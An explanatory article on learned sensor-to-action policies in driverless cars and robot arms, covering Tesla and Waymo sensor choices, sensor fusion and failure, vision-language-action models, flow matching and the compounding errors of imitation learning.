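# Agents that turn sensor data into action, and how they are simulated, tested and corrected

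## What these agents are and what is claimed for them

A driverless car and a robot arm that folds laundry work in the same basic way. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a computer uses the measurements to decide what to do next, and motors carry it out. For decades, engineers wrote the computer's software by hand, as separate programs for recognising objects, predicting how they would move and planning a path. In newer machines, a neural network has learned to do some or all of that work from recordings. This learned function, called the *policy*, takes sensor data and returns the next action or short sequence of actions. The *actuators* are the parts that act on the world, such as motors, brakes, steering racks and grippers.

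### The loop

If a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) and its cameras each take 36 pictures a second, it moves 42 centimetres in the 28 milliseconds between pictures. The policy combines the new pictures with earlier ones, the car's speed and its route, and returns two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The actuators apply them, the car moves, and the next pictures show the road from the new position.

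Each action changes the next input, so a small error can grow. If the policy points the car one degree away from the direction of its lane and does not correct, the car drifts 26 centimetres sideways every second and is about a metre out of place after four seconds. Careful drivers seldom get into that position, so a policy that has learned only from them has few examples of how to get back. A difference between the situations in the training data and those the machine meets is called a *distribution shift*, and in this case the machine's own driving causes it.

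The drift matters for testing too. In an *open-loop* test, engineers feed the policy a recording and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. The policy's outputs don't affect the recording, so the car in it never drifts. In a *closed-loop* test, on a road or in a simulator, the policy's actions affect the next sensor readings. A *rollout* is one closed-loop run from a starting situation to an end.

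A robot arm has the same loop with an instruction added. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ holds the camera images at time $t$, an instruction in words ("put the cup on the shelf") and the positions of the arm's joints. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ future actions. Chunks help because many of these networks compute only a few times a second, while the motors need commands tens of times a second. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 lasts half a second. If the arm finishes the chunk before using a new picture, it acts on an old picture for that half second. If somebody nudges the cup during that time, the gripper closes where the cup was and may tip it over, which changes what the next picture shows.

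Most such arms now run on a *vision-language-action model*, a network trained first on images and text and then to output robot actions. Engineers train these models, and the policies that drive cars, in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries actions, and training makes those that lead to better outcomes more likely. A system is *end-to-end* when engineers train everything from sensor data to action together, using errors in the action to adjust every part.

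### Two billion tokens into two

Tesla builds its cars' software end-to-end. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, described the task as "mapping two billion tokens down to roughly two tokens". A token is one unit of a network's input or output, and the two output tokens are the next steering and the next acceleration. He gave the talk remotely on 20 October 2025 to the *Workshop on Distillation of Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, in Honolulu.

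The sum behind the figure is in a post he published on X the same week, which appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). It assumes seven cameras, 36 frames a second, 5 million pixels a frame and 30 seconds of history, and it counts each square of 5 by 5 pixels as one token:

$$7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30 \div 25 = 1{,}512{,}000{,}000$$

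That is 1.5 billion, and the other inputs he lists add little. Thirty seconds of sound at 48,000 samples a second adds 1.4 million tokens even at one token a sample, and the readings of the car's own motion, at 100 a second, add a few thousand per channel. An eighth camera, which some Teslas have, would bring the total to 1.7 billion. The "2 billion" figure rounds this total up generously, and nearly all of the total is camera pixels. The article's summary gives the figure as 2 billion a second, which is about forty times too high. Speaking again in June 2026, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) called the camera figures an illustration, not the exact configuration.

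The ratio is a little less extreme than it sounds, because each new set of frames adds only about 1.4 million tokens. The rest of the window was there for the previous decision, and much of it is sky and tarmac. But the network has to respond to a pedestrian's foot between two parked cars, which may fill only a handful of patches. Using a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is not feasible either, because it compares every token with every other. At 1.5 billion tokens, that means more than $10^{18}$ pairs in each layer, on a computer that has to fit in a car.

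Elluswamy wants one network because good driving is full of small value judgements that nobody knows how to write down. He gives the example of a car that meets a large puddle on a two-way road with a clear view ahead. Crossing into the oncoming lane is normally wrong, but here it is right. He thinks it is much easier to learn such trade-offs from human driving than to code a weight for each. Other developers dispute how far a single network should do without structured outputs that separate software can use.

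### From ALVINN to driverless fleets

The approach goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van along a road using a camera and a laser range finder. In 2016 the chip-maker NVIDIA showed that a larger network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) notes that it did so only in fairly simple highway driving. The paper attributes the approach's revival in the 2020s to millions of hours of driving data from large fleets. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network, and in early 2026 NVIDIA released an open driving agent along with a simulator model and data for testing it. Robot arms went through a similar change in less time. Google's RT-1, in 2022, had 35 million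 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots. The term "vision-language-action model" comes from its successor, RT-2, in 2023. By Kadam and Parsa's count, most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their training data runs to 10,000 hours or more of people operating robots remotely, or 20,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people. Some of these models can clean homes that were not in their training data.

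Of the machines that now work without a driver, Waymo's cars have by far the longest record in the United States. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reports over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them and Atlanta for fewer than 9 million. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo served 15 markets by December 2026 and had earlier that year reported more than 500,000 paid rides per week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. A large part of these rides take place in California, where the regulator's data show 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026. Nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, so miles and rides measure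 different things. Waymo does not disclose its fleet size, but Bloomberg's estimates by city, which Herger (2026) cites in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 miles with no supervisor in the car, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, two thirds of it in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. The count excludes the San Francisco Bay Area because the rules there still require a safety driver. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised miles, so the October figure is safer to use.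 It is little more than a hundredth of Waymo's total. Elluswamy put the number of cars with Tesla's *supervised* software at 1.3 million worldwide in June. In those cars a person watches the road and remains responsible, so their accident record reflects the driver and the network together.

### Three claims

Someone who says a network can drive may mean that some network could represent the right mapping from sensors to actions, that training on the available data will find that mapping, or that people can show the trained network to be safe. Evidence for one of these claims can be very poor evidence for another.

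The easiest claim to accept is that a network can represent a workable mapping from sensor data to action. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't establish how big the network must be or how to find its settings, and a car's computer has only a fraction of a second for each decision. But people drive with two eyes and no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), so a workable mapping from roughly this kind of input exists. The main limit is the sensors. A parked van can look the same whether or not there is a child behind it, and any function of that picture must return the same action in both cases, so the best a policy can do is slow down for both.

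Whether training will find the mapping depends on the data, which Elluswamy counts among his three main difficulties. Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, most of it dull, and a network with 2 billion inputs can find many patterns that coincide with braking but are not reasons to brake. His example is shaking tree branches. Kadam and Parsa report the same problem in robot arms, where policies that learn from long histories can pick up cues that do not cause the correct action. This is one reason most of these models use only the current moment. They also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Elluswamy says that Tesla's first software for China drove there with no Chinese training data, though his evidence is a selection of the company's videos. The driverless miles are stronger evidence. For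 Tesla's camera-only version of the claim, the relevant figure is the 3.1 million miles, because Waymo's 270 million were driven in tightly controlled areas by cars that use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and so do little to support it.

A policy could be perfectly safe without anyone being able to know it, because nobody can test every input. The number of possible 5-megapixel images in 256 shades of grey has about twelve million digits. Elluswamy acknowledges the problem. The other two difficulties on his list are interpretability with safety guarantees, and evaluation, which he calls the hardest of all. He is fairly relaxed about the first, since the network that steers can also output a 3D reconstruction of the scene, a list of objects or a plain-language explanation for engineers to inspect when something goes wrong. These outputs help trace a fault that somebody has noticed, but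 they are much weaker as a guarantee of safety. By his own account, the control commands are the only output that matters in the car, and a network can list every object correctly and still brake too late. Its plain-language explanation also may not match the computation behind the steering.

He is less reassuring about evaluation. A policy can score very well in open-loop tests and then drive badly. Data picked at random from a fleet mostly shows uneventful highway driving. A car can go a year without trouble and then have one failure that stops the whole programme. Waymo's record is the best evidence so far from real driving. The company calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But someone had to allow the first million miles before these statistics existed, each software update changes the system they describe,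 and Waymo still had recalls in 2026.

Anyone who wants to show that a policy is safe therefore has to do a lot of work outside the network. They have to define the *operating domain*, the places, speeds, weather and tasks the machine is meant for (Elluswamy said in October 2025 that Tesla's driverless rides in Austin were limited to 40 miles an hour). They then have to set a safety target for that domain and work out how much evidence they need to show that the machine meets it. Road testing alone cannot produce that evidence quickly enough, so they also need a simulator. This may be a *world model*, a network that has learned to predict what the sensors will report next, given the past and the action taken. They have to compare the simulator with the real world before relying on it, then use it to search for failures too rare to wait for. While the machine operates, a separate *run-time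 check* has to test proposed actions or the state of the system, and there has to be a *fallback*, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person, for when the machine cannot safely continue. The decision to release needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After release, they have to find the failures that got through, partly from *interventions*, when a person took over or corrected the machine. They have to train on these failures and turn them into *regression tests* that every later version must pass.

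## Choosing the sensors and combining their data

Designing an agent begins with choosing its sensors, because its policy cannot respond to anything they fail to record. The main reason to put several types on one machine is that each type fails in different conditions.

| Sensor | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour, and so signs, traffic lights and lane markings | Darkness, glare, fog, dust, dirt on the lens |
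| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from the return time of laser pulses | Dense dust, snow or spray; distortion near very reflective signs |
| Radar | Distance and approach speed, from radio echoes | Coarse detail; false echoes from metal |
| Microphone | Sounds such as sirens, and their direction | Wind and traffic noise |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rate of turn | Small errors that build up over time |
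| Joint encoder | The angle of each joint in a robot arm | Slack or bending that the angle doesn't show |
| Force sensor | Push and twist at a wrist or joint | Drift and overload; little indication of where the contact is |
| Touch sensor | Pressure across a fingertip or palm | Wear; gaps between the sensitive areas |

A single camera does not measure distance directly, so a network has to infer it from the picture. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company develops a rival camera method, gives the example of telling an adult at 50 metres from a child at 25. A 1.8-metre adult at 50 metres and a 90-centimetre toddler at 25 both span about two degrees of the camera's view, so the network has to tell them apart by their proportions, shading or the road around their feet. Lidar measures the distance from the time a pulse takes to return,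 which is 333 nanoseconds for the adult and 167 for the child.

An inertial unit does not sense its surroundings. If its acceleration reading is 0.01 m/s² too high, a position calculated from the unit's data alone will be wrong by 18 metres after a minute.

Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*. Waymo (2026) reports that the sixth generation has fewer than half as many cameras, each with 17 megapixels, and cleaning systems to keep them clear. The cars' microphones often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into the cameras' view.

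### Lining up the readings

Software needs the position and orientation of each sensor, which engineers measure by *calibration*. If a lidar point has position $P$ relative to the lidar, its position relative to the car is $P' = RP + t$, where $R$ is a rotation for the lidar's angle and $t$ is its offset from the car's centre. At 60 metres ahead, an error of half a degree in $R$ shifts a point sideways by 52 centimetres, which is enough for the software to assign a cyclist the distance of the parked car beside her. On a robot, a one-degree error in the camera's angle misplaces a cup 60 centimetres away by about a centimetre, and the gripper can miss the handle. Knocks and temperature changes shift the mounts, so engineers have to repeat the calibration.

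Each reading also needs the time at which the sensor took it, which is earlier than the time at which it reached the computer. Suppose the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds out from the lidar's and the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour):

$$0.05 \text{ s} \times 30 \text{ m/s} = 1.5 \text{ m}$$

When the software combines the two streams, it misplaces a stationary object by 1.5 metres. For an oncoming car travelling at the same speed as the vehicle, the error is 3 metres. Engineers can measure a constant delay and subtract it. A network may even learn to correct for one, but its correction will be wrong if a workshop fits a camera with a different delay. Delays that vary with the load on the computer are harder to correct, so it is better for the sensors to timestamp their own readings using a shared clock.

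Some readings take time to collect, which causes errors even if the clock is perfect. A lidar that spins ten times a second needs 100 milliseconds for one turn, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time. Software uses the inertial unit and the wheel speeds to work out where the car was at each instant, then shifts every point to one common moment. This corrects only for the car's own motion, so the points on a moving lorry still show where it was when the pulse hit it, up to a tenth of a second earlier, unless the software also estimates the lorry's speed.

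If the lidar stops working, the policy's input still needs values where the lidar data would go. Zeros are a bad choice because a working lidar on an empty road may produce nearly the same array. Repeating the last sweep is no better if nothing marks it as old. Each sensor's input therefore needs to include the age of its data and a flag for missing data.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through a warehouse example. Or runs a company in this field. A robot moves at 1.2 metres a second, takes a quarter of a second to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 20 centimetres. Its stopping distance is

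$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ m}$$

A pallet blocks part of the view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but an old map shows the aisle as free. The instruction is harmless and the motor controller treats the map as current, so the robot drives on. If the software had marked the map as out of date, it could have slowed the robot to 1 metre a second, when it needs only 0.76 metres to stop.

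### Early, intermediate and late fusion

*Early fusion* combines readings while they are nearly raw, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel. It keeps all the detail, but any calibration error goes straight into the data.

In *late fusion*, separate networks each produce a list of objects, or even a whole plan, and a later step merges the results. Engineers can inspect each list, and a dead sensor spoils only one of them. But a network can discard weak evidence before the merge. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian being present are 1 to 100, and that a faint shape in the picture and a few lidar points each multiply those odds by 20. Either clue alone gives odds of 20 to 100, a probability of 17%, and two separate detectors would probably both report nothing. Together, if their errors are independent, the clues give odds of 400 to 100, a probability of 80%.

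*Intermediate fusion* combines the sensors' evidence before any detector discards it. Each sensor has its own network, called an *encoder*, that turns its readings into *features*, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the scene. Another network then combines the features. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time in this general way.

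Many of these networks combine features by *attention*, the operation with which a transformer compares tokens. For some part of the scene, the network computes a query $q$. Each feature $i$ has a key $k_i$, which the network compares with the query, and a value $v_i$, which holds its content. In simplified form, the result $z$ is a weighted average:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

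The sum can have any number of terms, so the streams do not need to have the same rate. In a tenth of a second, a camera may supply three or four pictures, a lidar one sweep and an inertial unit ten readings. Each feature includes its time and position, and the network learns in training how much weight to give a new picture relative to an older sweep. But the weights add up to one, so the network returns an average even when every input is bad.

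### When a sensor fails

A network that had every sensor throughout training may rely heavily on one and fail without it. Engineers counter this with *sensor dropout*, removing a whole sensor from randomly chosen training examples so that the network has to learn to use the others. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector trained with a dropout probability of 15%. It kept 87.9% of its overall detection score with no cameras and 79.7% with no lidar. Without lidar, it kept only 67.3% of its mean average precision, a measure of how completely and correctly it finds objects. The paper concludes that essential safety margins survive, but an average over objects cannot establish that, because it can hide a failure to detect a pedestrian.

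A dead sensor is also easier to handle than a degraded one, because software can usually tell when data has stopped, while a muddy camera keeps sending pictures. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten kinds of degraded input, where robustness depended strongly on the method used to combine the sensor data.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested how sensor faults affect driving by running several policies in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Every frame had a fault, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

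| Policy | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Both, ordinary attention (TransFuser) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, weighted by estimated reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With equal weights, a second, healthy sensor brought no benefit. Ordinary attention did much better, but its weights depend on what the features contain, not on whether the sensor is damaged. To train the best policy, the team deliberately damaged data and recorded where, so that the network could learn to estimate how reliable each patch was. The network then reduces the weight of bad patches and shifts weight between the sensors. As lidar damage increased from 0 to 90%, the weight on lidar fell from 0.25 to 0.01 and the weight on the camera rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

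I wouldn't put much weight on the exact margins. All the tests were run in simulation, scores varied by about 5 to 7 points over three runs, and the test faults came from the same 13 kinds the best policy had trained on. The reliability estimate barely responded to a colour shift. Even the best policy lost about half its score to infractions when its camera was corrupted, though it covered 91% of the distance.

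### Cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and dropped ultrasonic sensors a year later, and its robotaxis have only cameras. Cost is part of the reason. Cameras are cheaper than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American ride-hailing market will take millions of vehicles. The size of the saving is uncertain. Nebot and Berrio Perez give an estimate that Waymo's hardware costs ten times as much as a comparable Tesla's. Electrek says in *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) that it has heard a complete Waymo car will soon cost about $60,000, some $20,000 more than Tesla's. Over 200,000 miles, that difference comes to 10 cents a mile. Cheap sensors also bring more data, because the cars Tesla sells can record training data with the same type of sensor its robotaxis use.

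Elluswamy thinks the cameras already supply enough information. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he said in January 2026, according to New India Abroad. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors do harm. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post that Futurism quotes. The equal-weights policy in Tao's experiment shows that bad fusion can waste a good sensor. But better fusion of the same two sensors more than doubled the score, and the pedestrian sum above combines data from both sensors without having to choose between them. Musk also claimed that this conflict was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Three months later, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

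Waymo argues for combining several kinds of sensor because they provide redundancy and fail in different conditions. In a talk reported by Electrek, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepted that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching them. He thinks a service much safer than human drivers needs more, because with weak sensing the safety curve "flattens out way too early". In a Phoenix dust storm, a Waymo camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. When another car caught a branch that its wipers couldn't shake off, it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents those miles as settling whether cameras alone are enough, but they include no camera-only cars for comparison.

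A camera-only car in that dust storm can avoid hitting the pedestrian by pulling over or by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can see. It would be less useful in bad weather but could still be safe, provided that it detects when its view is obscured.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of cars with Tesla's supervised driving software. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. I think this is strong evidence against the system as it was, but weaker evidence against cameras in principle,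 because software that is better at recognising a washed-out picture might fix the fault.

Crash totals are even harder to interpret, because they mix the effect of the sensors with everything else. Electrek compares Tesla's robotaxis, which it says crash at about three times the rate of human drivers, with Waymo's cars, which it says have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes. The Waymo figure leaves out minor crashes, and Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and a separate check on every planned path.

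The cause of a single crash can also be hard to establish. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with the driving software on. Flashing lights may have dazzled the cameras, or the network may have misinterpreted a clear image. The driver monitor may also have failed to detect that he was asleep. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators have not established a visual cause or confirmed that the software was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

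A controlled comparison would be much more informative. Engineers could train two policies of the same size on the same drives, recorded by cars with all the sensors, but withhold the lidar and radar data from one policy. They could then run both through the same closed-loop scenarios in darkness, glare and dust, and count collisions and how often each car had to slow or stop. Companies could also publish crashes per mile on the road for each kind of visibility. Engineers could test Dolgov's prediction directly by checking whether the camera-only failure rate stops falling as Tesla improves the software without changing the cameras.

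### Touch

Robot hands raise a similar question. In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that robots will not learn to use their hands from video alone, which is how Tesla and the robot-maker Figure planned to train theirs. (Brooks's own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.)

His argument starts from the successes of end-to-end learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to record and prepare. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, and some respond to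 the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

But she does light it, using her eyes, the feeling in the rest of her hand and the sense of force in her muscles. The film shows that touch makes the task faster and more reliable. Its implications for a robot that never had touch are less clear, because she had learned the skill with working fingertips.

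The best argument that robots can do without touch sensors is what they already do with cameras. Kadam and Parsa's review includes models that clean homes they were not trained in, and robots now fold towels and T-shirts without touch sensors. These policies still get some information about contact indirectly, because a camera can show cloth creasing in the gripper and joint encoders show when the fingers stop short.

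Brooks accepts the folding results but quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says folding is a favourable case because a simple pinch is enough, the grasp is visible, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Many of these robots learned from people who operated them remotely. This training includes a record of the robot's own joint movements, so their success is little evidence that robots can learn from video alone.

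A better test would be to train the same policy with and without touch data on harder tasks, such as Holson's challenge of hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button. The fingers hide much of this work from the camera, and too much force tears the cloth. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that could supply the touch data. A person's hand moves a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, and touch sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record each contact.

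## Building and training the policy

Once the sensor readings are aligned, most current policies process them in three stages. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens, a transformer combines the tokens with the route or instruction, and an output stage produces a path for the car or commands for the robot's joints.

### From pictures to tokens

*Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder called Flex. In its standard setup, Flex receives 18 pictures, nine from a wide-angle camera and nine from a telephoto camera, both at the front of the car. Each picture is 320 by 512 pixels, so together they hold 8.8 million colour values. *Tokenisation* divides each picture into patches and turns every patch into a token, here a list of numbers describing its contents. This produces 640 tokens per picture and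 11,520 in all.

Many of these tokens repeat one another, because the two cameras record the same stretch of road and consecutive pictures differ little. Flex removes the repetition by *compression*. It adds 900 scene tokens, with starting values learned in training. Every token can draw on every other in eight layers of attention. Flex then discards the picture tokens and passes on only the scene tokens.

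The team compared this with a version that compresses each picture separately to 160 tokens, or 2,880 for the whole set. With 900 tokens, the transformer has about a tenth as many pairs of tokens to compare. The whole system sped up less, from 19 clips a second to 41, because attention is only part of the computation.

Compression also slightly improved the predictions. The model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. This error fell by about 5%, from 0.798 to 0.761. But the test is open-loop, and counting only the closest path makes the model look better than it would if it had to choose one, as a car must.

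The test is also a poor measure of what the compression discarded. In shorter training runs, going from two cameras to all seven reduced Flex's error only from 0.833 to 0.830. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two front cameras are enough for most of their test drives, which do not emphasise situations that need a side or rear view. If so, losing a cyclist beside the car from the scene tokens would barely change the score. In most recordings, such a detail doesn't help to predict the recorded path, so training does little to make the encoder keep it.

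### From tokens to movement

Flex feeds the scene tokens, along with one token for the car's recent motion, to a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model outputs the path as waypoint tokens, one after another, as a chatbot outputs words. Its inputs don't include a route, so at a junction they don't indicate which way the driver meant to turn. A car that has to reach an address needs the route as an additional input.

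*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model for robot arms from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model came out in April 2026 and is still the newest in the company's list of releases. It receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six frames per camera, taken a second apart. Its encoder compresses each camera's history into as many tokens as a single frame would take. The model also receives the joint angles and a text prompt containing the task (such as "peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and the speed and quality wanted. A transformer with 4 billion parameters, which started as a general model of images and text, combines these inputs.

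A smaller transformer with 860 million parameters, the *action expert*, takes the result as input and produces a chunk of 50 actions, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots. Each action typically gives a target angle for every joint, and a simple controller drives the motors to move the joints towards those angles.

Training the output stage to return the single most accurate prediction would be simpler, but it goes wrong when there are two good answers. Suppose a vase is in the way, and in the training data people moved the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of it half the time and 10 centimetres to the right the other half. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which would send the gripper straight into the vase.

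*Flow matching* avoids this by starting from random numbers and moving them towards one of the answers. In training, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain for an earlier model in the series, the software takes a recorded chunk of actions $A$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded chunk. The network sees the mixture and the observation $o$ and learns to output the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. When the robot is running, there is no recorded chunk. The network starts from fresh noise and takes a series of small steps of size $\delta$ in the direction $v$ that it computes:

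$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

In the vase example, the gripper's sideways position can represent the whole chunk. If the noise has a typical size of 10 centimetres and the starting sample is 6 centimetres to the right, a perfectly trained network moves it in five steps to 4.8, 4.0, 4.0, 6.6 and finally 10 centimetres. The position first drifts towards the middle, while the noisy value gives little indication of which side to choose, and then moves right. If it starts 6 centimetres to the left, it ends 10 centimetres to the left.

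The repeated steps take relatively little time because the network processes the observation only once and reuses the result. Black and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for one decision on a consumer graphics card: 14 for encoding the pictures, 32 for processing the observation, and 27 for all ten flow-matching steps. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that starts from the actions the robot has just carried out instead of from noise.

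π0.7 takes five steps. A decision takes 38 milliseconds in its simplest form and up to 127 milliseconds with the camera history and pictures of the goal, on a data-centre chip. At 50 actions a second, the robot carries out six or seven actions during the longer delay, so the new chunk has to join smoothly onto movements that are already under way. In training, Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 12 actions so that the model learns to continue from them. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions of a chunk before it switches to a newer one.

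### Why small errors compound

The easiest way to train such a network is imitation learning on recordings, because the person's own actions serve as the correct answers. But recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of how to recover from an error. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how much this can harm the network's performance.

Suppose a run has $T$ steps. A step costs 1 if the car is somewhere it shouldn't be and 0 otherwise, and the human driver's cost is 0. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy makes an error at step $t$ when it is in a situation that the human driver would reach, and let $e$ be the average of these probabilities over the run. Until its first error, the policy has done what the human would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore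 at most $e_t$. After that, the car may be in a situation absent from the data, where training places no limit on how badly the policy does. In the worst case, each of the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps costs 1. The expected cost $J$ is then

$$J \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = eT^2$$

With $e = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, which is 28 seconds of driving at 36 decisions a second, the bound is an average of 100 bad steps per run. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average would be $eT$, or 0.1. The policy is equally accurate in both cases, so the factor of 1,000 comes entirely from its inability to recover.

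The expected number of wrong steps reaches 100 only if all the risk falls on the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for 1,000 steps. If the risk is spread evenly over the run, the first error comes halfway through on average, and the expected number is about 50. A policy that usually recovers from its errors takes far fewer wrong steps than in either case, so engineers try to teach policies to recover.

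Action chunks help a little. A robot that carries out 25 actions per decision makes 40 decisions in 1,000 steps instead of 1,000 decisions. If the error rate per decision stayed at 0.0001, the bound would fall from 100 to 4. In practice, 25 actions are harder to get right than one, and the robot reacts more slowly.

Lower-quality data also helps. Black and colleagues first train the policy on a broad mixture that includes mistakes and recoveries, then on a smaller set of good demonstrations.

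A policy trained on demonstrations that contain mistakes can learn to repeat them. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues label each episode with its speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the stretches that contain mistakes. When running the robot, they ask the policy for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested this on laundry folding by training on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and then on all of them. Adding the poorer data could make the robot worse without the labels, but it kept improving when they were included. The training data also includes attempts by an earlier model as it learned by RECAP, a form of reinforcement learning.

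In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a more direct remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

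$$J \le J_{\text{expert}} + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error rate that the chosen type of network can reach on all the collected situations, including those that the policies' own actions led to. If the policy makes one error and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run, the total cost rises by at most $u$.

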